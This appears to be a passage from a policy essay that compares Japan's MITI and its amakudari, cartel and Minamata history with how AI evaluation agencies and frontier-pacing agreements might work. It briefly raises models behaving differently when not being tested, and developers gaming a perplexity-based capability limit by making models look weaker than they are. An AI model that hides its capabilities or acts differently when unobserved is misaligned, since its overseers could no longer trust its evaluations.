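In 1976, 1,136 of 44,518 applicants (2.6%) passed the main version of the exam. Nearly a fifth of applicants usually didn't show up, so the pass rate among those who took it was probably about 3%. In 1964, when MITI still controlled foreign currency, the pass rate was 11.5%. The exam was therefore much less selective in the ministry's strongest years than it later became.

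Only about half of those who passed the civil service exam joined the government, and ministries competed for the best of them. In the mid-1960s, a man with the third-highest score chose the Finance Ministry over MITI after lunch with an older member of his university's English club.

University of Tokyo graduates made up 37% of successful candidates in 1976. In 1967, a third of the university's applicants passed, compared with 1.5% of applicants from private universities. The political scientist Gerald Curtis, in Columbia University's *The Government of Modern Japan*, says that most elite officials came from the University of Tokyo's law faculty. That was true of the generalists who rose highest, but by Koh's figures, 58% of the people hired through the main exam in 1976 had qualified in science, engineering or agriculture.

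New recruits then rose through the ministry together, changing posts every two or three years. Seniority mattered more than merit until they reached the middle ranks. Sahashi Shigeru, MITI's vice-minister during the steel dispute, complained that the system made ability meaningless. Nobody from a company or university could join above entry level, and officials resisted political appointments below the minister. Passages from Johnson's book, reproduced on a UMass Boston course page, describe officials working long hours, studying abroad and attending lectures by older colleagues, some of whom had left for industry or politics.

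MITI's career system produced loyal officials who were hard for politicians to replace. But an AI agency most needs engineers who have spent years training models at a developer, and under this system it could not hire them into senior posts.

### Learning from companies

Few MITI officials were specialists even in economics. According to Johnson, only two of the ministry's higher career officials had doctorates in the subject before the 1970s. The ministry began using modern economic theory in its planning only after 1957, when Ueno Kōshichi, who had studied the theory while recovering from tuberculosis, became vice-minister.

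MITI officials made up for their short time in each post through contact with companies. A bureau or section dealt with each major industry every day, and the industry's trade association collected figures on output, costs and investment plans. An official who had arrived six months earlier could call the association and find out which companies were about to build a plant. But the companies knew that he would soon move on and that he had no other quick way to check what they told him.

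The ministry took larger questions to deliberation councils, which were standing advisory bodies of business people, academics and others. Officials chose the members, supplied the papers and usually drafted the report. Companies could object before a policy became final and hear what their rivals would accept. Johnson reports that MITI approved a program of technology imports only after its advisory committees agreed the time was right. The Industrial Structure Council, founded in 1964, gave the ministry its first sustained analysis of industrial policy.

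Critics in Japan have called these councils *kakuremino*, a cloak of invisibility, because officials could use them to present their own plans as the advice of independent experts. An AI council would have the same weakness. It also could not decide whether a particular model had passed a test for weapons misuse, because developers will not discuss an unreleased model in front of competitors. The council could help agree on how to test models, but officials would have to settle each result with the company in private.

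### Embedded autonomy, reciprocal consent and capture

Such close contact with companies can make officials better informed or more obedient to industry. The sociologist Peter Evans argued in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995) that officials in successful developmental states are close to companies but can act against their wishes. Merit-based recruitment and long careers make them loyal to the ministry, which gives them autonomy. Officials who have ties to companies but lack this autonomy end up serving the industry, a problem known as capture. Regular dealings with companies also help officials learn what is feasible and give them people to negotiate with. Without such ties, they tend to make impractical demands.

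The political scientist Richard Samuels was less convinced that officials led. His history of energy policy, *The Business of the Japanese State* (1987), describes "reciprocal consent", in which companies accept the government's jurisdiction over a market and keep much of the control over what happens in it. Okazaki (2017) is closer to Samuels than to the view that the ministry directed industry from above. It credits industrial policy with helping Japan become a high-income country, but attributes this to MITI's interactions with others, who restrained and corrected its attempts to intervene too much.

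The differences show when officials and a company disagree. Suppose an AI agency's experts think a model needs two more months of safeguard work, but the developer wants to release it now. Officials with embedded autonomy would insist on the two months if their evidence was good, and would use their knowledge of the company to look for a faster fix. Under reciprocal consent, the two sides might settle on three weeks, with the agency promising not to press for a new law. Captured officials would ask only for the delay the company had already planned.

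All three would end in a friendly announcement, so outsiders would struggle to tell them apart. The 1966 steel deal looks most like reciprocal consent, because Sumitomo accepted MITI's scheme but won its exemption for exports. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 lasted about as long as the testing it had already planned, so the episode is weak evidence about how independent American officials are.

### How amakudari worked

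Retired officials moved into companies, a practice called *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), because of how ministries promoted people. Each higher level had fewer posts, and when one member of an entering class became vice-minister, the others resigned so that none had to take orders from a classmate. In the mid-1980s, new vice-ministers were 56 on average. A superior might also give an official a "tap on the shoulder", suggesting retirement and offering help finding a job. Leaving this way raised the official's lump-sum retirement payment by a third.

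The ministry usually arranged a retiring official's new post. Sometimes a company asked for a particular official, or an official approached a company he had helped. For two years after they retired, the law barred officials from joining profit-making firms closely connected with the offices where they had served in their last five years. But the National Personnel Authority could waive the ban if the official's ministry recommended it, and in the 1970s it rejected between 3% and 7.4% of requests. It approved 252 cases in 1986, including 25 from MITI.

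Retirees from the highest ranks often joined firms as advisers, because approval for that title was believed to be almost automatic, and most became directors once the two-year ban ended. Others went to public corporations, which the ban did not cover. Koh cites a labor federation's count showing that in 1986 retired officials held 379 of the 489 executive posts at 83 such corporations. MITI had supplied 54 of these officials, more than any other ministry.

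Second careers helped the government afford good officials. Most section chiefs interviewed in 1985 estimated that they earned half to two-thirds of what their former classmates earned at major companies. A well-paid post at 55 made up some of the difference, at no cost to the taxpayer.

Amakudari can be read as a way of passing information between the ministry and companies. A former official could explain to a company what the ministry was worried about, and tell the ministry what the company could realistically do. Koh notes that the practice could make administrative guidance more effective. In his figures, technical officials' share of approved moves rose from 26% in 1965 to 56% in 1985, which gives some support to the view that companies wanted expertise.

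The other reading is that companies were paying for past leniency or buying more of it. Koh was not very concerned about this. Japanese ministries made decisions in groups, so a single official could seldom do a company a favor. Recorded bribery was also rare. The government disciplined 12 employees for it in 1985, down from 228 in 1965.

Officials can be lenient without being bribed, and group decisions offer little protection when the whole group expects to retire into the same industry. Because the ministry found jobs for its retirees, the whole ministry had to stay on good terms with employers, which made it hard to be strict with them. In 1985 the Finance Ministry's placement officials complained that they had to "lower their heads" to find posts for retirees.

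### Evidence from banks

Researchers have studied these moves most closely in banking, where profits and bad loans measure how well companies did. The banks dealt with the Finance Ministry and the Bank of Japan, so the results are only indirect evidence about MITI.

Central Banking's *Japan's regional banks make use of 'amakudari'* reports a count by the research firm Teikoku Databank for the 2003 fiscal year. Former officials held 110 of 1,514 directorships at 111 regional banks, or 7.3%. That averages about one on each board of fourteen, too few to outvote the other directors but enough to give a typical bank someone who knew its supervisors.

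*Monitoring the Monitors* tested whether the authorities used these appointments as a policy tool. It examined whether profitability, main-bank relationships or industrial group membership explained which private banks took retired officials onto their boards. Officials tended to move to banks with poor profits. If the jobs were simply rewards, one would expect more officials at healthy banks, so this result favors the idea that the authorities sent officials to monitor weak ones. But the result is also consistent with weak banks recruiting officials for their ministry connections, since those banks have the most to gain from them.

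In *Did Amakudari Undermine the Effectiveness of Regulator Monitoring in Japan?*, Horiuchi and Shimizu (2001) found that regional banks that hired retired officials tended to hold less capital and build up more bad loans. They argued that the practice had weakened supervision.

The two findings are compatible. Officials may have gone to banks already in trouble and then helped them put off dealing with their problems. Or they may have improved those banks, but not enough to match healthy ones. Suppose a troubled bank would have had bad loans equal to 10% of its lending, and a former official got this down to 8%. If healthy banks without former officials averaged 3%, the appointment would still look harmful. Studies of MITI's subsidies face the same difficulty, since struggling industries got more help.

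The evidence at least counts against relying on former officials as a safeguard. Japanese banks had many of them on their boards in the 1990s and still lost enormous sums on bad loans.

### Staff who can test a model

Today's AI institutes recruit in almost the opposite way from MITI. The UK AI Security Institute hires mid-career specialists, many of them from developers and universities. Geoffrey Irving, who joined as research director, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It advertised most salary offers as between £65,000 and £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service but far below what leading developers pay.

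The American office, CAISI, has had similar people but much less money. Paul Christiano, who became its head of AI safety in 2024, had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. If each evaluator costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the office's reported budget of $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Turnover at the top makes this worse. CAISI lost two directors within months, whereas MITI's vice-ministers had usually spent three decades in the ministry.

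The British institute's results show what a government can do with enough specialists. The institute's paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network without human help. The network was designed to be well defended, and the institute had not planted a way in. Both models took it over in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

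CAISI's more than 40 evaluations suggest that a small public body can test AI models if it has the right staff, though the number doesn't show how good the evaluations were. MITI's generalists could not have designed such tests, even those who had scored highest on the civil service exam.

MITI's generalists had skills that testers may lack. Someone has to turn a test result into a request, work out what the company will accept, and persuade other ministries to agree. A good evaluator may have no interest in this work. An AI agency probably needs both generalists and specialists, with the specialists senior enough to stop negotiators from bargaining away findings they don't understand.

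### What outside testers can't see

Evaluators often need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and only the developer can supply one. A testing body without legal powers therefore depends on the developer's cooperation, and a developer that disliked a published result could cooperate less next time. Technical skill helps officials know what to ask for, but they also need the autonomy to insist on it.

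Testing a finished model also misses much of what the developer knows. The developer's staff have seen how the model behaved during training, and they know which problems they fixed and which they only hid. They also know whether a stronger version exists and what the company already uses it for internally. Evaluators may be unable to confirm that the version they tested is the one customers will get, or that the model behaves the same way when nothing indicates that it is being tested. A model's answers reveal almost nothing about how well the company guards its weights.

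Officials depend just as much on the company for commercial facts. When a developer claims that a month's delay would cost it $400 million, a cyber expert can't tell whether the figure is inflated. MITI's daily contact with an industry helped with this problem, because an official who had heard several companies describe their costs could recognize an exaggeration.

An AI agency could get some of the same benefit by talking regularly to each developer's engineers and security staff as well as its government relations team. It could also ask for training records and internal incident reports and compare them across companies. Those conversations would create the closeness that worried critics of MITI, so the agency would need staff who could stay independent of the developers.

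### Two directions of movement

Johnson points out that elites in Japan moved from government into business, while those in the United States mostly moved the other way, often through political appointments. Many Americans then return to business. Koh cites a *New York Times* estimate from the 1980s that about a thousand people a year passed through the Pentagon's "revolving door". A recent example from AI is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, who joined Anthropic in 2025.

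Evaluators can have personal and immediate conflicts of interest. Someone testing a model may hope to work for its developer within months, and an evaluator who has just come from industry may still own shares in a former employer. However, a later move to a developer does not show that an evaluator went easy on it. Developers want people who understand testing and government, and an evaluator can impress them by finding a flaw that their own staff missed.

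Under amakudari, a young official's reward, a job in industry after retirement, was decades away, and the ministry would normally arrange it. This made a corrupt bargain over a single decision less likely, but it gave everyone in the ministry a lasting reason to keep the industry prosperous and friendly. Rules about individual conflicts of interest could not remove that reason. The most serious Japanese example is nuclear regulators' ties to power companies.

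For AI, amakudari, the movement of retiring officials into industry jobs, looks worse than movement from industry into government. MITI could spread its retirees over dozens of industries, so offending one steelmaker ruled out few jobs. An agency that placed its staff with five or six frontier developers would lose a large share of its openings by offending one of them. Amakudari also brings no new knowledge into the agency, whereas recruits from industry bring recent experience of how developers train their models, which officials can't easily get any other way.

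### Cooling-off periods and secondments

Governments can limit the damage from the revolving door by making former officials wait before they join firms. Japan's two-year ban failed because the ministry that wanted to place an official also recommended the exemption. Britain's rules, as Koh described them in the 1980s, were stricter. For two years, a former official needed approval to join any firm that had financial dealings with the government, even if the firm had not dealt with the official's own department.

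American law restricts what former officials do more than where they work. They can never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, and senior officials must wait at least a year before lobbying their old agency. They can still take a job at an AI developer the day after they leave government and advise it privately on how the government's tests work.

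A complete ban on joining developers would prevent this, but it would also deter the people an AI agency most wants to hire, because they would give up high pay now and their best job prospects later. Paid leave is fairer. If ten of the 40 evaluators in the earlier example left each year and the agency paid each of them to stay away from developers for six months, the cost would be $1.25 million, an eighth of CAISI's budget. Most secrets about a particular unreleased model would be out of date after six months, although knowledge of the test methods would stay useful for longer.

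Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed time, are a cheaper way to get expertise. An engineer from a developer would know the latest techniques and could spend a year building test software for the government. But the developer would still decide the engineer's next promotion, so the agency should not let the engineer help assess models from that developer or its rivals. Universities and national laboratories can lend people with fewer conflicts of interest, though these people may know less about how the largest models are trained.

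An agency could also post its own staff inside developers, where they would see training runs and security practices that no outside test reveals. After a year in a company's office, they might start to adopt the company's views. MITI's practice of moving officials every two or three years would reduce this risk, and because there are so few developers, an agency could rotate staff faster. An evaluator who spends six months at each of three companies would also learn which has the best safeguards.

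## Limiting competition between rivals

A developer may agree with the government's experts about a danger and still refuse to slow down, because it expects its rivals to take the lead. MITI officials saw a related problem in steel, oil and petrochemicals. They called it "excessive competition" (*katō kyōsō*) and often responded by helping companies agree to compete less.

### Excessive competition

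MITI used the term "excessive competition" for rivalry that led companies to build more plants, or charge lower prices, than the industry as a whole could afford. A steel mill costs nearly as much idle as running, especially if the owner has borrowed to build it and has promised its workers permanent jobs. In a slump, each company therefore keeps producing as long as the price covers its ore and coal. When they all do this, the price falls below the full cost of production. Most economists would let the weakest companies close, but MITI feared that bankruptcies would spread to banks and suppliers.

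One remedy was the recession (or depression) cartel, which became legal in 1953. With approval from the Fair Trade Commission, Japan's antitrust agency, companies could agree to limit output if prices had fallen below average production costs and many producers might otherwise have to close. By the mid-1960s Japan had more than a thousand legal cartels of various kinds, most of them for small businesses. Richardson (1993), in *The Political Economy of Japan*, lists approved cartels among MITI's policy tools, alongside import quotas and protective tariffs. The ministry could also arrange production cuts through guidance, as it did in the 1965 steel dispute.

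Investment scheduling was meant to prevent gluts. Companies told MITI and an industry committee which blast furnaces or ethylene plants they wanted to build. The committee compared the total planned capacity with forecast demand, then tried to settle who would build now and who would wait.

Some writers credit Japanese culture for such cooperation. Johnson disagrees, pointing out that Japanese companies did not cooperate during almost half of the fifty years he studied, and that the government often deliberately induced them to cooperate. If he is right, other governments could induce cooperation too, although they might also reproduce the side effects.

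### Quotas that rewarded overbuilding

Officials who share out a production cut need some basis for each company's quota, and capacity is an obvious one. But a company can then get a bigger quota by building a plant that nobody needs.

Suppose five steelmakers can each produce 100,000 tons a year, but customers want only 400,000 tons. Each company earns 6,000 yen per ton sold, after paying for materials and fuel, and each ton of capacity costs 3,000 yen a year, used or not. Each company's quota is proportional to its capacity. Company A considers adding 25,000 tons of capacity. The figures are invented, and profits are in millions of yen.

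| Who builds | A's quota (tons) | A's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80,000 | 180 | 180 |
| Only A | 95,200 | 196 | 157 |
| Only the four rivals | 66,700 | 100 | 125 |
| Everyone | 80,000 | 105 | 105 |

Company A does better by building, whatever the others do. The same is true of each rival, so they all build. They end up with 625,000 tons of capacity for the same 400,000 tons of sales, and their profits fall by more than 40%.

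In *Planning in Japan* (1975), the economist Komiya Ryūtarō argued that Japanese companies overinvested mainly where their products were alike, a single number could express their capacity, and officials or trade associations used that number to set allocations. Cotton spinning, with its allocations by registered spindle, fits his description. On this view, the ministry helped to create the excessive competition it complained about.

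Petrochemicals suffered from a different mistake. In 1967 MITI and the industry set a minimum capacity of 300,000 tons a year for new ethylene plants. Officials expected only a few companies to build plants that large, but nine went up within about five years. Companies treated the minimum as a target because those that failed to reach it risked losing their place in the industry.

It is hard to say how much overbuilding the quotas caused, because companies also had good reasons to expect growth. In Johnson's figures, iron and steel output rose by half between 1965, the year of the disputed cut, and 1967, and much of the "excess" capacity of 1965 was soon useful. But output fell by 7% between 1973 and 1978, and a company that had built for growth still had to pay for the added capacity.

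### The oil cartel cases

The companies in these arrangements also took a legal risk. In 1974, after a sharp rise in oil prices, prosecutors brought criminal charges over two oil industry agreements. In the first, the refiners' trade association set how much crude oil each member could process. In the second, twelve oil companies agreed on five price increases during 1973. The defendants argued that they were following MITI's guidance.

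The Tokyo High Court decided both cases in September 1980. It found the association's production quotas illegal but acquitted the defendants, because MITI's long involvement had led them to believe the quotas were lawful. It convicted the companies and their executives in the price case, and the executives received suspended prison sentences.

In February 1984 the Supreme Court upheld most of the price-fixing convictions. It accepted that MITI could give guidance on prices without a specific statute if circumstances required it, the methods were socially acceptable and the guidance did not conflict with the basic purpose of antitrust law. A company that cooperated with lawful guidance could have a defense, even if its conduct looked like a violation. The oil companies could not use this defense because MITI had asked only to approve a ceiling on price increases, and they had agreed among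 themselves to raise prices to that ceiling once MITI approved it.

The judgment protects a company that follows a lawful request, but not companies that make a private deal and then get a ministry to approve it. That is a problem for the MITI model, because companies often drafted the plans that officials later endorsed. The Fair Trade Commission warned in its 1994 guidelines that antitrust law still applies when companies follow guidance that has no specific legal basis. No MITI official stood trial in the oil cases, so the companies alone bore the risk of an arrangement that the ministry had encouraged.

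### Proposals to pace AI

AI developers now make their own version of the argument about excessive competition. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies and democratic governments to govern the pace of AI together. In a follow-up published on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a complete pause but thinks the industry must slow down enough to handle the most dangerous period safely. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier.

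MITI mostly worried that competition would ruin the companies. The pacing proposals aim to prevent harm to people outside the companies, which gives them a better justification than a steel cartel had. But an agreement to slow down could also benefit the companies that make it, by reducing their spending on the race or keeping newcomers out.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company moved the start from November to January to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that calls this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right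 direction that does not go far enough. A delay can set one company back considerably and still do little to slow the field, because its rivals can keep training.

Another of Anthropic's measures is a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference is what one would expect if Anthropic were willing to wait that long only when its rivals had to as well.

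On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits, applying to several companies, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a series of agreed steps, with safeguards required before each one.

The limits need a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing them partly on perplexity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, or token. If a test text has N tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

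perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. At 50%, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity is better, so an agreed limit would set a minimum for each developer's models until that developer has adequate safeguards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which leaves out much of what makes a model capable. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, so it can become much better at hacking or research without predicting ordinary text any better. A limit on perplexity alone would give companies a reason to do more of this training.

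Companies could also game the measure. They normally want high benchmark scores, but under a limit they would want a model to look weaker than it is. They could leave out training data that resembles the test, or train the model to predict the test text badly. These problems are serious if perplexity is the only measure, but less so if it is one warning sign among several, which is closer to what Pachocki suggested.

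### What a coordinating ministry could add

An agreement works only if each company expects the others to keep it. In the earlier example of a one-month delay, waiting cost a developer $400 million if it waited alone and $150 million if its main rivals waited too. Suppose the developer thinks the delay is worth $250 million to it, because it values safety and wants to avoid lawsuits. If q is the probability that all its rivals wait, it will agree when

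150q + 400(1 − q) < 250

That requires q to be above 0.6. If four rivals decide independently and a single defection costs the developer the full $400 million, each rival must be about 88% likely to keep its word. Agreements among more companies are more fragile, and modest doubts about each company can be enough to prevent them.

A ministry could reduce those doubts by holding confidential data. Companies don't want to show rivals their training results, and sharing them could create antitrust problems. Officials could collect the results and announce only whether every company was within the limit. They could also keep a common test text secret, so that no developer could train on it, and correct for technical differences between models. For example, models divide text into tokens of different lengths, so their perplexities per token are not directly comparable.

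Monitoring would need more than test scores, since an unreleased model can still help its developer build the next one. Amodei's first essay proposed evaluators with the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The voluntary White House accord of September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Large training runs need enormous data centers, so they are easier to monitor than the unregistered spindles that MITI failed to control. A new training method that a few researchers discover in small experiments is much harder to detect.

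Companies would also have to trust the ministry. The American testing office now answers to White House officials who negotiate with developers, and a company out of favor might hesitate to give those officials its most valuable secrets.

### Limits based on present capability

Whether a pacing agreement would repeat the quota effect depends on how it sets each company's limit. Suppose that from July each developer may raise its score on some capability index by at most 10% over its own score at the end of June. A developer at 100 could go to 110, but if it rushed to reach 120 by the end of June, it could go to 132. Every developer would have the same reason to hurry, so announcing the limit would set off the race it was meant to prevent. Sharing out computing power according to the chips each company already owns would give companies a similar reason to rush to expand their data centers.

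Altman and Brockman's proposal mostly avoids this, because its limits are based on human ability rather than each company's position. A company would gain no extra allowance by being ahead when the agreement began. But under a common limit, a developer could still stockpile chips, data and training methods, then jump ahead when the limit moved. The longer the limit held, the larger that jump could be. Perplexity is also the kind of measure Komiya warned about, a single number that officials use to decide who may do what.

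The incentive could be useful if the next step depended on safeguards. Companies that wanted to move up would then compete to build better ones, provided officials could tell real safeguards from imitations. Officials would also have to decide who benefits when one company succeeds. Letting only that company advance would give it a strong reason to invest in safeguards but little reason to share them, while letting every company advance might lead each to wait for another to do the work.

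### What competition law allows

A company may lawfully decide to slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, but agreeing with rivals to do so is legally riskier. Amodei wrote in September that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

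On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times their losses). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked documents. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that a slowdown makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

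A good motive would not be enough to win an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because the Sherman Act doesn't let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed on release dates would have to overcome that precedent. They would face less legal risk if they shared information about attacks or developed common tests, while each remained free to choose its own release date.

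Official encouragement protects companies from antitrust liability even less in the United States than in Japan. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices, and some federal officials knew about it. The Supreme Court held that officials' approval would not have given the companies immunity, because only Congress could grant it. If an AI ministry arranged a joint delay by request, the developers would still be exposed to antitrust liability.

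The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' views, shows little support for a new exemption. Most contributors preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. Such a letter would not stop consumers from suing. One contributor pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

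The president already has a stronger tool in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows companies to make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them an antitrust defense for actions within those agreements. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. Officials used Section 708 during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It requires a threat to national defense, and the hacking abilities of AI models might qualify. But using it to restrict production would be unusual, and companies could expect a court challenge.

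The Trump administration has shown little interest in granting AI companies an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar response from the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, although they also suggest how to structure safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument against a broad exemption than against supervised agreements with a narrow purpose and an end date.

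European law is also strict. Article 101 of the EU treaty specifically prohibits agreements that limit technical development or investment. In 2008 the EU's top court ruled against Irish beef processors who had planned to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter, even though a government task force had recommended rationalization. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers should therefore avoid any agreement that limits how good their safeguards can be.

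But Article 101 permits agreements that bring benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. The Commission used this exception in 1999 to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. A common minimum standard for protecting model weights looks similar. An agreed halt to training would be much harder to justify, especially since the companies would have to show that it was indispensable. If a law ordered every developer to halt training, they would not need an agreement.

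### Foreign developers and open weights

MITI's cartels had protection from foreign competition that an American pacing agreement would lack. Tariffs and import controls limited the risk that Japanese steelmakers would lose customers to foreign steel if they cut output and prices rose. An American limit on AI would not bind developers in China, including those that publish their models' weights.

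Discussing the training delay, Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If every American developer stopped training for six weeks and Chinese developers continued at full speed, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The loss might be smaller, since developers who are behind learn from what the leaders release.

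Amodei wants to keep the American lead through export controls on chips while seeking safety agreements with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious. The disagreement is mainly about how long safety work will take. Domestic pacing could help a great deal if a few months are enough, but no national ministry could provide enough time if the work takes a decade.

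Import controls would not close the gap either. A government could protect its own developers' sales by forbidding domestic cloud companies to host foreign models, but it would have much more trouble finding copies people had already downloaded. Foreign steel could hurt Japanese producers only if somebody in Japan bought it, whereas criminals abroad can use an open-weight model to attack American hospitals even if no American company runs it.

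## Promotion and safety in the same ministry

An AI disaster could hurt many people who had no dealings with the company that made the model. MITI dealt with this kind of harm when factories polluted the air and water, as did its successor, METI, with nuclear power. Both ministries were also promoting the industries that endangered the public.

### Minamata

From 1932, the chemical company Chisso released waste containing methylmercury into the sea from its factory in Minamata, a city in southern Japan. The factory used mercury to make acetaldehyde, an ingredient of plastics. Fish absorbed the methylmercury, and people who ate the fish suffered numbness, loss of vision, paralysis and convulsions, and often died.

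The factory was important to both the local and national economies. According to the European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, a history by Yorifuji, Tsuda and Harada, the factory employed almost a fifth of the city's workers and paid half the local taxes. By 1959 it made 85% of Japan's octanol, another plastics ingredient, which the country had previously imported.

On May 1, 1956, a doctor at the company's hospital told the public health office about patients with an unexplained brain disorder. By the end of August, doctors had found 30 cases, 11 of them fatal. In November, researchers at Kumamoto University concluded that a heavy metal in fish from the bay was poisoning people, and suspected the factory's waste. They later recommended a ban on fishing or the use of the Food Sanitation Act, which another prefecture had used against poisonous shellfish in 1950. The local prefecture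 tried to use the Act in 1957. According to Masano's *Has Japan Learned the Lessons of Past Pollution Crises?*, the Ministry of Health and Welfare refused because there was no clear evidence that all the fish in the area were contaminated.

Officials could have stopped people from eating the fish at Minamata without knowing which metal had contaminated it. An AI agency would repeat their mistake if it waited for researchers to explain how a model learned to help people make weapons before holding the model back.

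In 1958 Chisso quietly moved its discharge from Minamata Bay to the mouth of a river, which spread the mercury along the coast. MITI knew about this, and in October 1959 it ordered the factory to send the waste back into the bay, but did not order it to stop releasing the waste. That same month, cats at the company hospital developed Minamata disease after doctors fed them the factory's waste. Chisso stopped the experiments and kept the result secret.

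On November 12, 1959, a Health Ministry committee reported that an organic mercury compound caused Minamata disease. The committee ceased to exist the next day, according to a chronology from Pollution Solutions Online, and government research into the cause ended with it. That same day, the MITI minister, Ikeda Hayato, told the cabinet that it was premature to link the disease to mercury. The government acted as if Ikeda were right, though the timing doesn't prove that MITI had the committee closed. *An Examination of "Minamata Disease General Investigation and Research Liaison Council"* (2010), a Japanese history paper, describes how a later official council made the mercury finding look uncertain.

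In December, Chisso announced a new water treatment system, and its president drank a glass of supposedly treated waste water. The system did not remove methylmercury. The company also made small payments to victims, and George writes in *Minamata as a Window on Modern Japan* that people wrongly assumed the problem was over.

Chisso continued to discharge methylmercury until 1968. In 1965 doctors found the same disease in Niigata, where another company was making acetaldehyde. The government officially recognized the cause in September 1968, almost nine years after the committee's report. A cheap mercury-free process became available that year, so recognition cost the industry much less than it would have in 1959.

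By September 2011 the government had recognized 2,273 people as Minamata disease patients. Tens of thousands more had symptoms typical of methylmercury poisoning but no official recognition. Some victims were children whose mothers had eaten the fish during pregnancy.

In *Fifty Years of Minamata Disease, Origin of Japan's Environmental Problems*, Japan's Ministry of the Environment admits that the government should have recognized Chisso as the likely source of the disease by about November 1959. It says officials probably failed to act because they worried about the local economy and national growth. The chronology in the ministry's *Minamata Disease The History and Measures* shows that lower courts disagreed about whether the state was legally liable. In 2004 the Supreme Court held the state liable because, from January 1960, it had failed to use its powers under the water pollution laws.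 MITI was responsible for using those powers against factories like Chisso's, so a lack of leverage doesn't explain its inaction.

The conflict between promotion and safety explains MITI's behavior better than it explains the whole failure. The Health Ministry was not responsible for promoting the chemical industry, yet it had refused to use the food law two years before Ikeda spoke.

### Who forced the turn against pollution

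Smoke was a more widespread problem than mercury, and the national government was slow to deal with it too. In 1955, business opposition kept a Health Ministry pollution bill out of the Diet, Japan's parliament. A 1962 law set limits on sulfur oxides, but they were too loose to help.

City governments acted first. Fujikura, in the World Bank Institute's *Local Approaches to Environmental Compliance* (2005), describes how Yokohama's socialist mayor, Asukata Ichio, negotiated pollution controls for a planned coal power station soon after taking office in 1964. The plant's emissions were MITI's responsibility and the city had no authority over them, but a contract let the city veto the resale of the land for the plant. The city allowed the sale in return for a signed agreement that the power company would burn low-sulfur coal, use the best available equipment and admit city inspectors. The coal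 reduced sulfur oxides in the exhaust to about 250 parts per million, when the national limit was 2,200.

Other companies that wanted to expand in Yokohama signed similar agreements. Some lawyers doubted that these were enforceable, but companies kept to them because the city's approval ended residents' protests. The method did not work on existing factories that had no plans to expand.

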